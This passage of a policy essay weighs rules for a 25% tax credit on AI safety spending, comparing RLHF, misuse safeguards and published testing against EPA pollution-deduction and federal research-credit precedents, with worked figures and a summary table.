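Most RLHF on a chat product would fail this test, but the misuse safeguards and published tests would pass, so the $100 million claim would again earn $7.5 million. The result is much less clear for safe-completion training, where the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. Because the reward is zero if either score is zero, neither helpfulness nor safety is the main purpose.

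Because the test is all or nothing, a developer also has a lot to gain from describing its purpose carefully. If officials accept that slightly more than half of the $70 million was for safety, the credit rises by $17.5 million. Even a sincere purpose doesn't settle the two questions that matter for the subsidy, which are whether the work reduces harm and whether the developer would have paid for it anyway.

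EPA's guidelines for the pollution deduction contain a more useful version of the test. The equipment's purpose must be to improve air or water outside the plant, so equipment that protects only the workers inside is ineligible. A safety credit could likewise require that the work protect people who neither make nor buy the product. A biology filter would pass, but training that stops a model from inventing court cases for a law firm mostly wouldn't. An official can more easily judge who a failure would hurt than what the developer intended.

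### Counting a share of the cost

A rule can count part of the cost of work that has two functions. In an example from the IRS rule on pollution equipment, a $100,000 machine reduces water pollution and also serves another function. If the EPA attributes $30,000 of the cost to reducing pollution, the company can deduct that $30,000 early.

EPA explains that excluding such machines might discourage sensible designs and encourage less efficient ones with a single function. A credit for AI safety work could have the same effect if it paid only for separate safety runs. OpenAI's single safe-completion run improved both safety and helpfulness, so such a credit would have rewarded the company for keeping its old method.

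Dividing each project's cost takes judgment, so a rule can set the share in advance, as the federal research credit does for software. The credit has stricter conditions for software that a company develops for its own internal use, but the Treasury Department and IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2016) notes that many systems serve both the company's back office and its customers. The rules presume that such software is internal, but let the company separate out the parts that outsiders use. If the two functions are too interwoven to separate, 25% of the spending can count, according to The Tax Adviser. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal says this applies if the company reasonably expects at the start that outsiders' interactions will make up at least 10% of the use.

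A safety credit could borrow this structure by presuming that RLHF is product work unless the developer can separate out the part that protects outsiders. Suppose the developer has separate records for $10 million of the $70 million, and the other $60 million is interwoven. If at least 10% of the interwoven comparisons concern harm to outsiders, $15 million, a quarter of the $60 million, would count. A developer at exactly 10% would have spent only about $6 million on those comparisons. One at 9% could reach the threshold by shifting roughly $600,000 to them, and would collect $3.75 million more in credit. A share that rose smoothly with the proportion of comparisons about harm would avoid this jump.

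Counting a flat share of RLHF spending is simpler. If 20% counts, the eligible amount is $14 million plus the $30 million of other work, and the credit is $11 million. But the developer gets 5 cents for every extra dollar of RLHF, whether it pays raters to penalize answers that help with fraud or to reward a friendlier tone. A flat share limits how much the government spends on RLHF but gives the developer no reason to choose work that improves safety.

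### Paying the extra cost of the safer version

Another rule counts only what a developer spends beyond the cost of a less safe version of the same product. Suppose the chat model would have needed $64 million of RLHF just to follow instructions and please its users. The remaining $6 million of RLHF counts, along with all spending on misuse safeguards and published tests, since the less safe version wouldn't have had them. The eligible amount is $36 million, and the credit is $9 million.

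This rule does influence what developers spend money on. Another $1 million of comparisons about fraud earns a $250,000 subsidy, while more training on tone earns none because it would raise the cost of both versions equally.

The developer usually hasn't trained the less safe version, so it has to estimate what the ordinary training would have cost. Every $1 million it removes from that estimate adds $250,000 to its credit. If the developer has already trained a second version for an equal-capability comparison, an official can use the cost of that run instead of the estimate.

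EPA avoids the problem by counting equipment added to a production process, not the process itself. If a copper smelter installs a cleaner furnace followed by a plant that turns its waste gas into sulfuric acid, the acid plant qualifies and the furnace doesn't. The acid plant has its own price and isn't needed to make copper. Likewise, a classifier that screens a model's answers has its own budget, and the model can run without it.

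But this approach favors added equipment over safer design. An iron foundry that replaces a dirty furnace with an electric one gets nothing under the pollution rule, even if this removes the need for a filter. A developer that trained its model without dangerous biological knowledge might also get nothing, while a competitor whose model has that knowledge could claim the cost of the classifier it needs to keep users from getting it.

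Congress partly corrected this bias in 1976, when it extended the pollution deduction to equipment that prevents pollution from being created. The same law excluded equipment that significantly raises a plant's output, extends its life or reduces its operating costs. EPA set the limit at 5%. A safety credit could similarly cover safety work built into training, unless that work also improves the product by more than a set amount. The improvement would be hard to measure, because a model's score on a general test is only loosely related to what customers will pay.

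Even a perfect estimate of extra cost leaves out lost sales, which are the main cost of a broad biology filter. The rule also doesn't establish whether a developer would have done the work without the subsidy, so one that had already decided to spend the extra $6 million on RLHF would still collect $1.5 million for it.

### Paying only for growth

Crediting only the increase from $90 million to $100 million costs $2.5 million, a tenth of what the broad credit costs. It still appears to give the developer the same incentive as the broad credit, $250,000 for another $1 million of work.

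The incentive is actually much weaker, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. If the developer spends an extra $1 million this year only, its credit rises by $250,000 now and falls by $250,000 next year, as long as its spending keeps growing. It gains only by getting the money a year early. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today, the gain is

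$$250{,}000 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.1}\right) \approx 22{,}700$$

That makes the 25% credit worth about 2.3%. The value is the same if the developer spends the extra $1 million every year, because it receives the $250,000 only once.

A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the years before the credit began, would restore the full incentive. But it soon becomes outdated in an industry that grows this fast. If the developer's spending rose 20% a year from $90 million, it would reach about $557 million after ten years, and 84% of that would count as growth. Much of that growth would have happened without the credit because the company had become bigger.

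Growth in the total can also hide cuts in the most valuable work. Suppose last year's $90 million consisted of $55 million for RLHF, $25 million for misuse safeguards and $10 million for published tests. This year's claim would show a 20% cut in spending on misuse safeguards, yet the developer would still get $2.5 million because its RLHF spending rose by $15 million. Measuring growth separately for each kind of work would prevent this.

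The baseline also has to use the same definitions as the claim. Otherwise, a developer that classified its RLHF as product development last year and as alignment this year would report $70 million of growth without changing its training.

### Paying for publication or results

If only the $10 million of published testing counts, the credit is $2.5 million. This is the same as under the growth rule, but it subsidizes work that other developers can use for free.

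The publication condition in the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal is much looser. It requires developers to publish findings but doesn't specify how much of the spending those findings must cover, and it leaves the standards to the agencies that run the program. Without a stricter standard, a developer might publish a short paper on one reward model and claim the full $70 million. A better rule would count only the cost, including staff time, of producing what the developer shares, such as the test method and data.

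Some safety work is poorly suited to publication. For example, a full account of how a biology filter works could help people get around it. The proposal allows redactions for this reason, but a heavily redacted paper may teach other developers little. Misuse safeguards protect outsiders even if the developer publishes nothing, so a publication requirement would wrongly exclude this work from the subsidy.

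The government could also require a verified reduction in harm. The equal-capability comparison is one way to verify it, and it excludes any safety gain that comes only from a more capable model.

A results rule works best for techniques already in use, because developers can compare a model with and without them, and it works badly for exploratory research, which often fails. If a developer gets no credit for a failed method, it has less reason to try anything uncertain, and competitors may waste money on the same idea if nobody publishes the failure.

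Testing needs its own rule because it produces information. The EPA doesn't certify devices that only measure air quality unless they serve eligible equipment, since the devices don't remove or prevent pollution. A safety credit that copied this rule would exclude the published tests, even though finding a flaw is often the expensive part of fixing it. Tests that find no flaw should also count, or the developer would have a reason to stop testing where it expects to find nothing.

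### The same claim under each rule

The amount a developer receives for the next dollar it spends matters more than the total size of the credit, because only that amount can change what the developer does.

| Rule | Spending that counts | Credit at 25% | Credit for another $1 million of training on tone | Credit for another $1 million of misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on a broad list | $100 million | $25 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
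| RLHF excluded because it pays for itself | $30 million | $7.5 million | $0 | $250,000 |
| Main purpose is safety | $30 million | $7.5 million | $0 | $250,000 |
| 20% of RLHF, all of the rest | $44 million | $11 million | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Extra cost of the safer version | $36 million | $9 million | $0 | $250,000 |
| Growth since last year | $10 million | $2.5 million | $250,000, mostly lost next year | $250,000, mostly lost next year |
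| Published testing only | $10 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $0 |

Excluding RLHF saves the government $17.5 million compared with the broad list, without changing the developer's incentive to add misuse safeguards. The government could use some of the savings to raise the rate. A 70% credit on the remaining $30 million would cost $21 million, still less than the 25% credit on everything. It would also be high enough to start the shared research project that needed a credit of more than 60%.

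None of these rules can establish what the developer would have done without the credit. If it would have spent the $30 million on safeguards and testing anyway, the narrow credit costs less than a broad one but still adds no spending. But a subsidy is more likely to increase spending on safeguards and testing than on ordinary RLHF, and excluding work that was certain to happen lowers the cost of each additional dollar spent.

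### Matching the rule to the work

One definition of eligible spending could cover most techniques, though not all. It would include the direct cost of finding, measuring or reducing ways that an AI system harms people who neither make nor buy it, but only the amount beyond what the same system would have cost without that work. This combines EPA's outside-the-plant test with the extra-cost rule, and it doesn't depend on the developer's motives or profits.

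Under this definition, ordinary RLHF, instruction-following and work to reduce false statements would mostly be ineligible. The law should exclude them by name, so that a developer can't argue that every improvement indirectly helps somebody else. This would leave out some useful work, since a provider can spend too little even on errors that its clients care about. But a credit broad enough to cover that work would mostly pay for training that the developer needs in order to sell the product.

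Parts of RLHF could still qualify for a subsidy that covers their extra cost. The clearest candidates are comparisons in which people try to get the model to help with fraud or violence, and training the model to disagree with users who are wrong. Developers can record both separately from the rest of RLHF. Training a model to disagree may lower its user ratings and bring fewer users back. The extra-cost rule wouldn't compensate developers for that loss, but it would at least cover the raters' pay.

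The safety and commercial parts of safe-completion training and defenses against hidden instructions are harder to separate, so a fixed share suits them best. Safe-completion's share should be small, because users got most of the measured gain. Defenses that protect both an agent's customer and the people who write to that customer could justify a larger share. Either share would be partly arbitrary, like the 200,000-patient threshold, and officials should set one for each technique instead of a single figure for all dual-purpose work.

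The whole direct cost of safeguards against biological and cyber misuse should count, because the less safe version of the product has no such safeguards. Research on more precise filters should also count in full, even though it wins back paying customers, because subtracting those profits would stop the credit from changing the developer's decision. Leading developers already spend heavily on these safeguards, so it makes sense to credit only their spending above a fixed baseline. A developer that has never built a filter has a baseline of zero, so all of its spending would count.

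Developers should have to publish the results of safety tests and exploratory research to claim the credit, whether or not the work succeeds. Customers pay for little of this work and competitors can use the results, so the credit can apply to its full cost, and at a higher rate. If the results are too dangerous to publish, the developer could qualify by sharing them privately with other developers, which would protect outsiders more than publishing a paper with the useful parts removed.
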